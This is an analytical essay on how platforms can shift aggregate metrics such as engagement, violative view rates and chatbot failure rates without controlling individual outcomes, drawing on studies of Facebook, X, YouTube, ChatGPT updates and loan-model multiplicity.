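Outsiders could check whether the system is still running by repeating the paired experiment, which needs only an advertiser's account, a suitable audience list and $40 for each pair. If the Black share of the hair product ad's impressions still fell from over 60 per cent to about 43 per cent when the label changed to housing, the system would almost certainly still be running.

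## Raising engagement on a social media feed

Meta's advertising system can raise a bid for one user and lower it for the next. Other settings apply to everyone, such as the number of points a predicted comment adds to a post's score. With only one such setting, an operator can control a total exactly and still be unable to produce most combinations of individual results, even if nothing in the system is random.

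Feed ranking usually begins with predictions of what each user will engage with, as on Instagram. Facebook (2021) explained on its engineering blog that it also surveys users about which posts and interactions they find worthwhile, to help it decide how much each predicted reaction, such as a like or a comment, should count. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A simple way to combine such predictions is to multiply each probability by a weight, add up the results, and put the posts with the highest totals at the top of the feed.

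### One weight for Ana and Ben

Suppose a service predicts only likes and comments. It gives each post the score

P(like) + w × P(comment),

where P is the predicted probability and the operator chooses the weight w. Two posts compete for the top place in Ana's feed and in Ben's. X is a photograph that many people like and few discuss, while Y is a question that starts conversations.

| | Like X | Comment on X | Like Y | Comment on Y |
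|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

For Ana, X scores 0.30 + 0.01w and Y scores 0.10 + 0.03w. The scores are equal when w is 10, so she sees X below that weight and Y above it. Ben is more likely than Ana to comment on X, so he sees Y only when w is above 20.

| Weight on comments | Ana sees | Ben sees | Expected likes | Expected comments |
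|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | X | X | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Between 10 and 20 | Y | X | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Above 20 | Y | Y | 0.20 | 0.06 |

No weight shows X to Ana and Y to Ben, because any weight high enough to switch Ben to Y also switches Ana. An operator interested only in totals would have no reason to want this combination, since it would produce the same 0.40 likes as the middle row but only 0.04 comments. Ana and Ben might still prefer it, for instance if Ana finds the conversations under Y upsetting and Ben enjoys them.

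Now suppose there are n users, each with a different switching point. As the operator raises the weight, users move from X to Y one at a time, starting with the lowest switching point. The operator can therefore choose how many users see Y, but not which ones. Of the 2ⁿ possible assignments of posts to users, the operator can produce only n + 1. For ten users, that is 11 of 1,024.

The operator still has more control than the player with Kenny's cards, who can choose neither red nor black. It can ensure that Ana sees X by setting the weight to 5, or that Ben sees Y by setting it to 25, but it cannot do both. Using the weight to determine what one user sees also changes what other people see. If Ben's switching point is in the middle of those of a million users, a weight that guarantees Y for him also guarantees it for about half a million others. An override that placed Y at the top of Ben's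 feed would not change anyone else's.

More weights give the operator more freedom. With ten weights, some of which may be negative, it can give ten users any combination of X and Y as long as their predictions differ enough from one another. But a standard result in geometry implies that for a million users, ten weights can produce at most about 5.5 × 10⁴⁸ of the 2^1,000,000 possible assignments, so the operator cannot produce nearly all of them. It can use shared weights to control individual results only when there are about as many weights as users.

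### What a randomised test measures

The operator can learn how the weight affects a total without knowing anyone's switching point. It can randomly assign users to two groups, keep the old weight for one and use a new weight for the other. Random assignment makes large groups very similar on average, so a difference between them that is too big to be due to chance must come from the weight. If the operator repeats the test with higher and lower weights and the average changes with the weight each time, it has good evidence that it controls the average.

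Write Yᵢ(1) for the time that user i would spend on the service under the new weight and Yᵢ(0) for the time under the old one. The effect on that user is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and the average effect is

average of Yᵢ(1) − average of Yᵢ(0).

Each group supplies one of these averages, so the test can estimate the difference between them. It cannot estimate the effect on Ana, because she is in only one group and nobody observes what she would have done in the other.

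Suppose that under the old weight Ana would watch for 10 minutes, Ben for 20 and Chloe for 30. Here are two ways a new weight could raise their average by one minute.

| | Old weight | New weight, first possibility | New weight, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 11 | 31 |
| Ben | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| Chloe | 30 | 31 | 21 |

Either everyone watches for one minute more, or Ana watches for 21 minutes more and the others each watch for nine minutes less. The new viewing times are 11, 21 and 31 minutes in both cases. A test on millions of people like these three would give the same results either way, even if the operator compared every viewing time in the two groups, not just the averages.

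The operator can narrow the possibilities by looking at smaller groups. If people who used to watch for 10 minutes now average 31, the second possibility is much more likely. But that figure is still an average over people who resemble Ana in ways the operator has measured. Switching Ana back and forth between the weights would isolate the effect on her only if the earlier weight had no lasting effect and nothing else in her life changed. The operator can learn exactly how the weight changes Ana's feed by running the ranking program on her history once with each weight, but this doesn't show how the weight changes her behavior.

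A test on some users can also miss effects that appear only when every feed uses the new weight. People who post for a living have little reason to change what they post while most feeds still use the old one.

### Facebook's change in 2018

In late 2017, Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. The company decided to rank its News Feed by a new metric called "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in January 2018 that he was changing his product teams' goal, which had been to help people find relevant content (Fortune, 2018). *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the feed would favour posts that friends were likely to discuss and would show less from publishers and businesses. Mosseri, who ran News Feed, added that users could still choose "See First" for a page they followed, which let them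 control part of their own feed regardless of the general weights.

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes Facebook's point scale, based on internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger was worth 9 points. According to the unofficial *Engagement Weight Calculator*, Twitter's published code uses a similar ratio, with 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like.

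Facebook's staff had little more than a month to produce the first version. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions mattered to them, and used earlier experiments to estimate how much more people post when they receive extra likes or comments. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company also ran three tests on some of its users before the launch.

With a weight of 30, the feed would show Y to both Ana and Ben. The expected number of reactions from the two of them would fall to 0.26, from 0.63 with a weight below 10. But if a comment is worth 30 points, their expected score would rise from 1.5 to 2.0, so whether the change raises engagement depends on whether engagement is measured in reactions or points.

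Reports of the real change also disagree about one of the totals, time spent. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that in tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. In a November 2019 note cited by Metz, staff wrote that the change had increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. Both accounts could be true, since time in the feed is different from time on the whole platform, but neither article resolves the matter.

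By either account, Facebook could move several of the totals it chose, though less reliably than a single test would suggest. In April 2018, its staff found that the new metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, the company was combining the new metric with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that the metric no longer helped increase visits. Facebook had to keep measuring and adjusting because the effect of the same weights varied by place and over time.

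People who post also responded to the weights. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The Polish figure is one team's estimate about itself, and parties may like to blame an algorithm for their own choices. Facebook's data scientists independently found that reshares contained a great deal of misinformation and violent content, and worried about the heavy weight on them. A company spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

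The company could also have pursued the same general aim in a different way. Its staff proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Early tests on posts about health and civic matters reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if it substantially reduced the engagement metric. Later that year, the company planned to cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, having already lowered it from 5 points to 1.5.

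### Many ways to raise one total

A 30-point rise on Facebook's scale could come from thirty likes, six emoji reactions or one long comment, before any adjustment for how close the people are. The comment could be congratulations on a new baby or an insult. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention on a quantity ambiguous when setting the quantity does not determine the values of its underlying causes.

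Total cholesterol combines LDL, which tends to cause heart disease, and HDL, which tends to prevent it. In an invented example, people with a medium total have a 10 per cent risk of heart disease if their HDL is high and their LDL is low, but an 80 per cent risk if their HDL is low and their LDL is high. The average risk in this imaginary population is about 48 per cent, so bringing everyone's total to medium could greatly reduce heart disease or greatly increase it, depending on which combination results.

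A randomised trial would not reveal this problem. If researchers gave half the patients a drug that produced the medium total through high HDL, they would find that a medium total reduces the risk. The finding would be true of that drug, but another drug might produce the same total and the opposite result. Something similar seems to have happened with real diets. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models (2017)* recounts that some early experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it.

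Ambiguity does not always matter. If the risk of heart disease depended only on the total, every way of reaching that total would have the same effect on the risk. An intervention can also have a definite effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another. For example, a company's advertising revenue might depend almost entirely on total viewing time, regardless of who watches what. Total viewing time would then predict revenue well, but it could still be a poor guide to how the service affects its users.

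Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, give a formula for the linear case. Let the total be A = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₖAₖ, where Aⱼ is the amount of component j and αⱼ is its weight in the total. Suppose one more unit of component j changes some outcome by βⱼ. If an intervention that raises A by one point changes component j by dⱼ on average, then the d's must satisfy

α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₖdₖ = 1,

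and the effect on the outcome is

β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₖdₖ.

The α's belong to the metric and the β's describe how the world works, but the d's depend on how the operator raises the total. Among a hundred pairs of users like Ana and Ben, raising the weight from below 10 to above 20 produces three more comments and 40 fewer likes. If a like is worth 1 point and a comment 30, the total rises by 50 points, as it would with 50 extra likes. If each comment leads to two minutes of quarrelling and likes lead to none, the new weight adds six minutes of quarrelling, while the extra likes add none.

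The effect can also depend on whose behaviour changes. *Phenomenological Causality (2022)* gives an example with two pairs of variables in which the influence runs in opposite directions. Suppose the amount Ana watches affects her mood, while Ben's mood affects how much he watches. An operator can raise their average viewing by one minute if it gets either of them to watch two more minutes, but the average mood changes only if it chooses Ana. It could also get Ana to watch ten more minutes and Ben eight fewer, which would raise the average by the same amount but affect Ana's mood more.

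One remedy is to describe the intervention in more detail. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models (2021)* calls for modellers to state how an intervention on a total changes its components. For example, a doctor who considers only diets that have similar effects on LDL and HDL could speak of the effect of lowering total cholesterol with those diets. Similarly, raising engagement by increasing the weight on comments from 10 to 30 has a much more definite effect than raising engagement by some unspecified means, although the effect may still vary by country and year, as Facebook found.

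### Experiments with real feeds

In a project with Meta, researchers tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 United States election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. After three months, the change had no significant average effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Other experiments in the project reduced reshares, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements, and found no effect on polarisation either.

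These results show that a platform can change the average time people spend, and much of what they see, without measurably changing their average attitudes over three months. Some individuals' attitudes may still have changed, since opposite changes can cancel out in an average. The results also don't cover what would happen if everyone had the new feed and people began to post differently.

Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for each person. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking for each of 806 users, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. Because each person rated both feeds, the study provides more information about individuals than an ordinary test does. But it measures only immediate reactions to tweets, and its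 main results are again averages.

Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) than those in the chronological feed. Users liked the ranking's choices slightly better overall (by 0.06) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). The ranking increased the total time people spent on the platform, according to Twitter's own earlier tests, while selecting political tweets that users were less likely to say they wanted.

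The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets each user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly fell. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and the engagement ranking had already picked about half of them. A platform with more tweets to choose from might do better.

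*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which 4,965 users were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people who began with the algorithm, switching it off reduced engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level, and had no significant effect on political views.

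The researchers think the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow after it was off. If so, an operator cannot always undo the effect of a setting by restoring the old one. This would also explain why switching Ana back and forth may not reveal the effect on her. Alternatively, the two groups may have been different kinds of people, since those on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the result, because about three times as many people started with the algorithm as without it.

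The experiment also illustrates how little we can learn about individuals from an average. Among people who began with the chronological feed, 76.8 per cent of those who stayed on it and 82.1 per cent of those assigned to the algorithm said afterwards that they used X no less than before. Chance variation aside, these figures are consistent with the algorithm making nobody cut back, but equally consistent with it making nearly 18 per cent of people cut back and stopping another 23 per cent from doing so.

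Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party compared with warmth towards one's own. Other changes to the ranking have affected it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, published in 2025, in which Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move polarising posts down people's feeds on X. After ten days, polarisation had fallen by the equivalent of 2.1 points on a 100-point scale of how warmly people feel towards a party.

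Stray and colleagues extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives. Two of these promoted constructive posts, and one of them also demoted toxic ones. Of the other three, one replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties, one replaced them with posts likely to appeal to both sides, and one added news from reliable sources.

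Across all five, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Positive experiences with the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations. All these effects are small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. The increase on X still suggests that X's own ranking was not getting as much time from these users as it could have.

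Four of the five alternatives appeared to increase time on X, but their effects on other outcomes differed. Adding news reduced a broader index of polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but made reported experiences worse by 0.068. Promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones reduced polarisation by almost as much, 0.042, without making reported experiences worse by a statistically significant amount. These comparisons are less certain than the combined results because each alternative had only about 1,400 users and the measures of experience and polarisation cover all three platforms together.

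## Lowering a measured harm rate in videos and chatbots

Companies that rank posts and videos for engagement also try to limit how often people see material that breaks their rules. YouTube measures this with its violative view rate, and Meta uses a similar figure called prevalence. Both are fractions of views:

rate = (views of content that breaks the rules) / (views of all content).

YouTube publishes one rate for all its rules except those on spam, while Meta publishes a separate rate for each kind of violation. YouTube counts a view when someone watches a video for any length of time. Meta counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen or when the person clicks to enlarge a photo or video, and it leaves out private conversations. Facebook (2019) compared this rate, which it calls prevalence, to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Each view of a violating post adds one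 to the rate's numerator, so a post that nobody sees adds nothing.

YouTube's first published violative view rate was 0.16 to 0.18 per cent for the last quarter of 2020, down from 0.63 to 0.72 per cent three years earlier (*Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*). By the last quarter of 2024 it was 0.08 to 0.09 per cent, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Facebook's first published figure for hate speech was 0.10 to 0.11 per cent (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives Facebook's figures for the second quarter of 2026 as 0.07 to 0.08 per cent for nudity and sexual activity, and 0.20 to 0.21 per cent for violent and graphic content.

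### A few thousand views a day

Nobody could review every view, so both companies review a sample. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) explains how YouTube does this. Barnett is a statistician at MIT, and Google commissioned and paid for his review.

Software gives most videos a score for how likely they are to break the rules. YouTube sorts views into four groups by the video's score and puts views of unscored videos in a fifth. Each day it draws random views from every group, with extra views from the riskier ones, and trained reviewers check the videos. YouTube then multiplies each group's rate of rule-breaking views by the group's share of all views and adds the results. Barnett tested the method on an invented population of views like this one.

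| Risk group | Share of all views | True rate | Views sampled | Violations expected in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low | 10% | 0.50% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle | 5% | 1.0% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High | 1% | 5.0% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

The 4,000 sampled views would contain about 24 violations, or 0.61 per cent, because the sample deliberately overrepresents risky views. Weighting the groups by their real shares brings the estimate back to the true rate of 0.20 per cent. A simple random sample of the same size would contain only about eight violations, and its daily estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points, compared with 0.054 for the weighted sample. Over a whole quarter, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.01 points, which matches the margins YouTube reported for late 2020 and early 2021.

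YouTube can use the sample to estimate how common violating views are to within about 6 per cent but, as Barnett points out, cannot use it to identify the violating views outside the sample, which are nearly all of them.

### What moves the rate

A video that breaks the rules and gets 1,000 views an hour will have 10,000 after ten hours. If moderators remove it after two hours instead of ten, they prevent 8,000 of those views. If they leave it up but the ranking shows it to a tenth as many people, it gets only 1,000 views in that time. Demotion can thus lower the measured harm rate without any removal, which is one reason Facebook (2021) gave for preferring prevalence to statistics about removed posts.

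A new rule can change the rate without changing what anyone watches. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised the violative view rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Some videos that had been acceptable now counted as violations. A company could likewise lower its rate immediately by permitting something it used to forbid.

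Meta's measured rate of violent and graphic content on Facebook has changed for several reasons in a short time. The company explained the changes in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and in its latest enforcement report.

| Quarter | Measured rate | Meta's explanation for the change |
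|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q2 2025 | Higher | Efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new review procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "Real world events" |

If these explanations are right, Meta has some control over the rate, since more cautious enforcement raised it and adjusted detection lowered it. But the measured rate roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, partly because of events outside Meta's control. The increase in the third quarter of 2025 is a different case, because retraining the people who label a sample can change the measured rate without changing what users see.

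### More violating views at a lower rate

The number of violating views can rise while the violation rate falls. Suppose a service has 100 billion views in a quarter and 0.20 per cent of them, or 200 million, break its rules. A year later the rate has fallen to 0.15 per cent, but quarterly views have grown to 150 billion, so 225 million break the rules. The number rises whenever total views grow by a larger factor than the rate shrinks.

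YouTube's rate fell by a factor of about eight between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. If the two figures are comparable, the number of violating views also fell unless total views grew more than eightfold. This is hard to check because YouTube declined to disclose how many times people had watched the violating videos when it introduced the rate, according to the NZ Herald.

Andre Oboler, who runs an Australian charity that monitors online hatred, argues for counting views per person instead. In the Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, he calculates that 100,000 Australian Facebook users see hateful material about 577,000 times a year, or nearly six times each. His worldwide total of 5.8 billion views looks wrong, because at that rate 3 billion users would have about 17 billion views. But he is right that the unit affects how serious a figure sounds.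 If people see 30,000 posts a year, six hateful ones are only 0.02 per cent of the total.

### The true rate and the measured rate

A company can measure only the violations that its reviewers recognise. Let r be the true rate, s the share of violating views that reviewers label correctly, and f the share of acceptable views that they wrongly label as violations. Apart from sampling error,

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f.

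Suppose 0.10 per cent of views are of violating content, and reviewers recognise 65 per cent of those views and wrongly flag no others. The measured rate is then 0.065 per cent. If better training helps reviewers recognise all of them, the measured rate rises to 0.10 per cent, although users see exactly what they saw before. These numbers are invented, but Instagram reported a change of about this size. Its measured rate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to reviewer training and new review procedures. When better measurement raised the same rate earlier that year, Meta said there was "no actual increase in views" of the violating content.

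Labelling acceptable content as rule-breaking can matter even more, because nearly all content is acceptable. If reviewers make this mistake on one acceptable view in 1,000, a service where nothing breaks the rules will have a measured rate of 0.10 per cent. Meta sometimes has two people review the same view, with a third to settle disagreements. The range it publishes with each rate accounts for sampling error but not labelling errors. Barnett did not assess the quality of YouTube's labels.

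A platform can also change its enforcement and its measurement at the same time. The measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the first half of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to large language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. But it had said in March that its next reports would also reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so some of the fall may come from a change in how content was labelled.

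*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to label sampled content and checks its labels against a trusted set. This check is particularly important when similar models remove content and measure what remains. If both models miss the same kind of post, it stays up and is not counted in the measured rate.

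### One update for every conversation

Moderators may have time to find and remove a harmful video before a given user watches it. A chatbot writes a new answer for each conversation, so its developer has no answer to remove in advance.

A chatbot's language model writes an answer piece by piece. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the conversation so far and on the model's weights, a huge set of numbers shared across all users. To improve how the model responds to distress, developers train it further on examples of good and bad answers. This training changes the weights, so it can make particular answers more or less likely in any later conversation.

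On 3 October 2025, OpenAI released an update of this kind to ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that answers in such conversations fall short of the company's guidelines 65 to 80 per cent less often since the update. The guidelines describe good and bad answers in detail, and OpenAI uses them to train the model and track its performance.

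The updated model also did slightly worse than the August version on an unrelated set of factual questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 46 to 44 per cent and the rate of false answers rose from 49 to 52 per cent. OpenAI does not say whether the training on sensitive conversations caused these changes.

The average can also improve while some conversations get worse. The following example uses 1,000 invented conversations with people in distress.

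| Kind of conversation | Number | Failing answers before | Failing answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User describes the distress openly | 600 | 120 | 18 |
| Signs build up over many messages | 300 | 30 | 24 |
| User only hints at it | 100 | 10 | 14 |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 56 |

Failing answers could have fallen by 65 per cent overall while rising by 40 per cent among people who only hint. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that this happened, but the overall figure does not rule it out.

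### How often does the chatbot fail?

OpenAI evaluated the update by estimating failures in real conversations, asking clinicians to rate answers in difficult conversations, and using other models to grade answers in automated tests. For the automated tests, it published the share of acceptable answers. In the mental health test, for example, that share rose from 27 to 92 per cent, so failures fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a reduction of 89 per cent.

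| Reduction in failing answers | Real conversations | Clinicians' ratings | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 42% | 94% |

The columns are not directly comparable because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. OpenAI also chose difficult cases for the tests, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of their judgements. All three methods point to a real improvement, but its size depends heavily on the method.

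To estimate failures in real conversations, OpenAI has to find the relevant ones. It estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector found 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, then in a million messages it would find 90 of the 100 real cases and flag about 1,000 false ones. If the chatbot answered nearly all the false cases well, the failure rate among flagged messages would be far below the true rate for people in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to find enough real cases.

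The ten messages the detector misses may matter disproportionately because they probably contain the subtlest signs of trouble, which the chatbot is also likely to miss.

OpenAI published the reduction in the failure rate but not the rate itself. A 65 per cent reduction could take the rate from 20 to 7 per cent, or from 1 to 0.35 per cent. As with YouTube, the number of failures also depends on volume, but the number of sensitive conversations would have to nearly triple to cancel out a 65 per cent reduction.

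A later update dealt with signs of danger that emerge gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe answers about suicide and self-harm increased by 50 per cent in tests with long conversations. The corresponding fall in failures depends on the starting level. If safe answers rise from 60 to 90 per cent, failures fall by three quarters, but a rise from 20 to 30 per cent reduces failures by only an eighth. OpenAI did not give the starting level or an estimate for real conversations.

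The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that the model receives when there is a serious safety concern. With these notes, the general system can respond to more of Ana's history, but errors in them can also lead it to get that history wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

### One person's exposure

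Even a perfectly measured rate would not show how much harm one person encountered. If Ana watches 10,000 videos a year, 0.085 per cent of all views break the rules, and everyone faces the same risk, she will see an average of 8.5 violating videos a year. But as with the million users, the overall rate would be the same if a small group faced nearly all of the risk.

A company can learn more about one person by examining that person's records. In February 2026, a YouTube executive testified about a young woman's use of the platform in a California bellwether trial, an early test of many people's claims that YouTube and Instagram harm children. *YouTube-Watching Plaintiff Saw 17K Ads In 1 Year, Jury Hears* (Clough, 2026) reports that YouTube's data showed she had viewed over 17,000 advertisements in one year, or about 47 a day. Her lawyer suggested that she had spent an extraordinary amount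 of time on the platform.

Juries have since returned verdicts in lawsuits over Meta's and YouTube's products. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, said the verdicts showed that the companies had failed to make their products safe enough. Companies can appeal such verdicts.

The violative view rate would not measure harm from excessive viewing, because all the videos and advertisements the woman watched could have followed YouTube's rules. Each permitted video would even have lowered the rate slightly by adding to the total number of views.

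One person's conversation with a chatbot raises a similar problem. Suppose 2 per cent of answers to people in distress fail after an update, and Ana receives one of these answers. A reviewer could read it and judge whether it met the guidelines, but the overall rate does not show whether that particular answer failed. The rate also counts answers separately, while Ana may receive many. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, she would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one failure in 100 answers. Real answers within a conversation are not independent, since a misinterpretation in one answer may well carry over into later ones.

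### Removing any video, but not enough of them

Kenny's darts player can hit the board but cannot choose the spot. Moderators can have the opposite problem when they are able to remove any flagged video but not enough of them to lower the total noticeably.

If a service has 500 million views a day and 100,000 violating videos get ten views each, violating videos account for 0.20 per cent of views. If a team has time to remove 1,000 of these videos before anyone watches them, it prevents 10,000 views and lowers the rate to 0.198 per cent. This drop is too small to show up in YouTube's quarterly estimates, which have a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points. Uploaders may also replace the videos the team removes.

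Even a very large number of removals does not show how much harmful content remains. YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. By 2021, Facebook's systems were finding over 97 per cent of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Yet Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* describes leaked documents in which the company's researchers estimated that it acted on only 3 to 5 per cent of the hate speech on the platform.

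These figures are compatible. If there were 100,000 hateful posts and Facebook removed 4,000, including 3,880 it had found itself, it could report finding 97 per cent of the hateful posts it removed, even though 96 per cent of all hateful posts stayed up. Facebook rejected the criticism and pointed to prevalence, which does take account of the posts it missed.

Meta's experience in 2025 suggests that removals can fall without much change in prevalence. In January it announced that its automated systems would need more confidence before removing a post, and that it would rely more on user reports for less severe violations. Meta reported that it then acted on less content in a range of areas, while prevalence remained largely unchanged for most of them. The Online Hate Prevention Institute says that removals of hate speech on Facebook fell by 79 per cent. It argues that prevalence could have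 stayed almost the same only if users would never have seen most of the removed posts, or if the metric misses much of what they do see.

The first explanation is plausible, because some posts have very few viewers and others are removed only after most of their viewers have seen them. If it is correct, most of those removals contributed little to controlling the total. The second is also possible, because Meta's reviewers count only what they recognise as violations. We cannot tell from the published rates which explanation is correct. Other measures, such as demotion, may also have made up for some of the missing removals.

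Removing content also has drawbacks for the people who posted it. Meta estimated that about 9 per cent of Facebook's removals were mistakes at the end of the first half of 2026. A company can often lower its harm rate by removing posts on weaker evidence, but more of its mistakes will then affect people who broke no rule.

### Overrides for videos and conversations

YouTube and Meta can act on a particular video or account, and OpenAI can send a message to a different model. These interventions determine different parts of what happens to a person.

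| Intervention | What it determines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a video | Nobody can watch that copy | Other copies, and what Ana watches instead |
| Restricting an account | What its owner can do | What other accounts post |
| Routing a message to another model | Which model answers | What the answer will be |

Removing a video gives the operator the firmest control over one result. If the removal works, a particular viewer will not see that copy. But neither will anyone else who might have watched it, so removal overrides the result for the uploader more than for any one viewer. An account restriction applies more directly to one person, and the operator can reverse it. Meta lets users clear a first minor violation by completing a short course, and the programme removed over two million penalties in the first half of 2025.

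OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to models that spend longer reasoning. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system switches models temporarily, one message at a time (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each switch affects one conversation, but an automatic rule triggers it, so routing is a setting rather than an override. The second model may give better answers on average but can still fail.

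An employee who took over Ana's conversation could decide exactly what to tell her. That would be a full override, but it would be hard to provide for everyone who might need it. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

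## Loan and risk models that agree in total and differ over persons

A lender that scores applications with a statistical model usually judges the model by totals, such as how many applicants it approves and how many of its predictions come true. Two models can have the same totals and still disagree about whether a particular applicant should get a loan. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when several models are about equally accurate but make different predictions for some people.

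Suppose ten people apply for loans. Applicants 1 to 6 would repay and applicants 7 to 10 would default. The lender can choose between two models.

| Applicant | Would repay? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Approves | Refuses |
| 2 to 5 | Yes | Approves | Approves |
| 6 | Yes | Refuses | Approves |
| 7 | No | Approves | Refuses |
| 8 | No | Refuses | Approves |
| 9 and 10 | No | Refuses | Refuses |

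Each model approves six people and is right about eight. Its two errors are one bad loan and one rejection of someone who would have repaid. But the models give different answers for applicants 1, 6, 7 and 8. If Ana is applicant 6, she gets a loan only if the lender happens to use model B.

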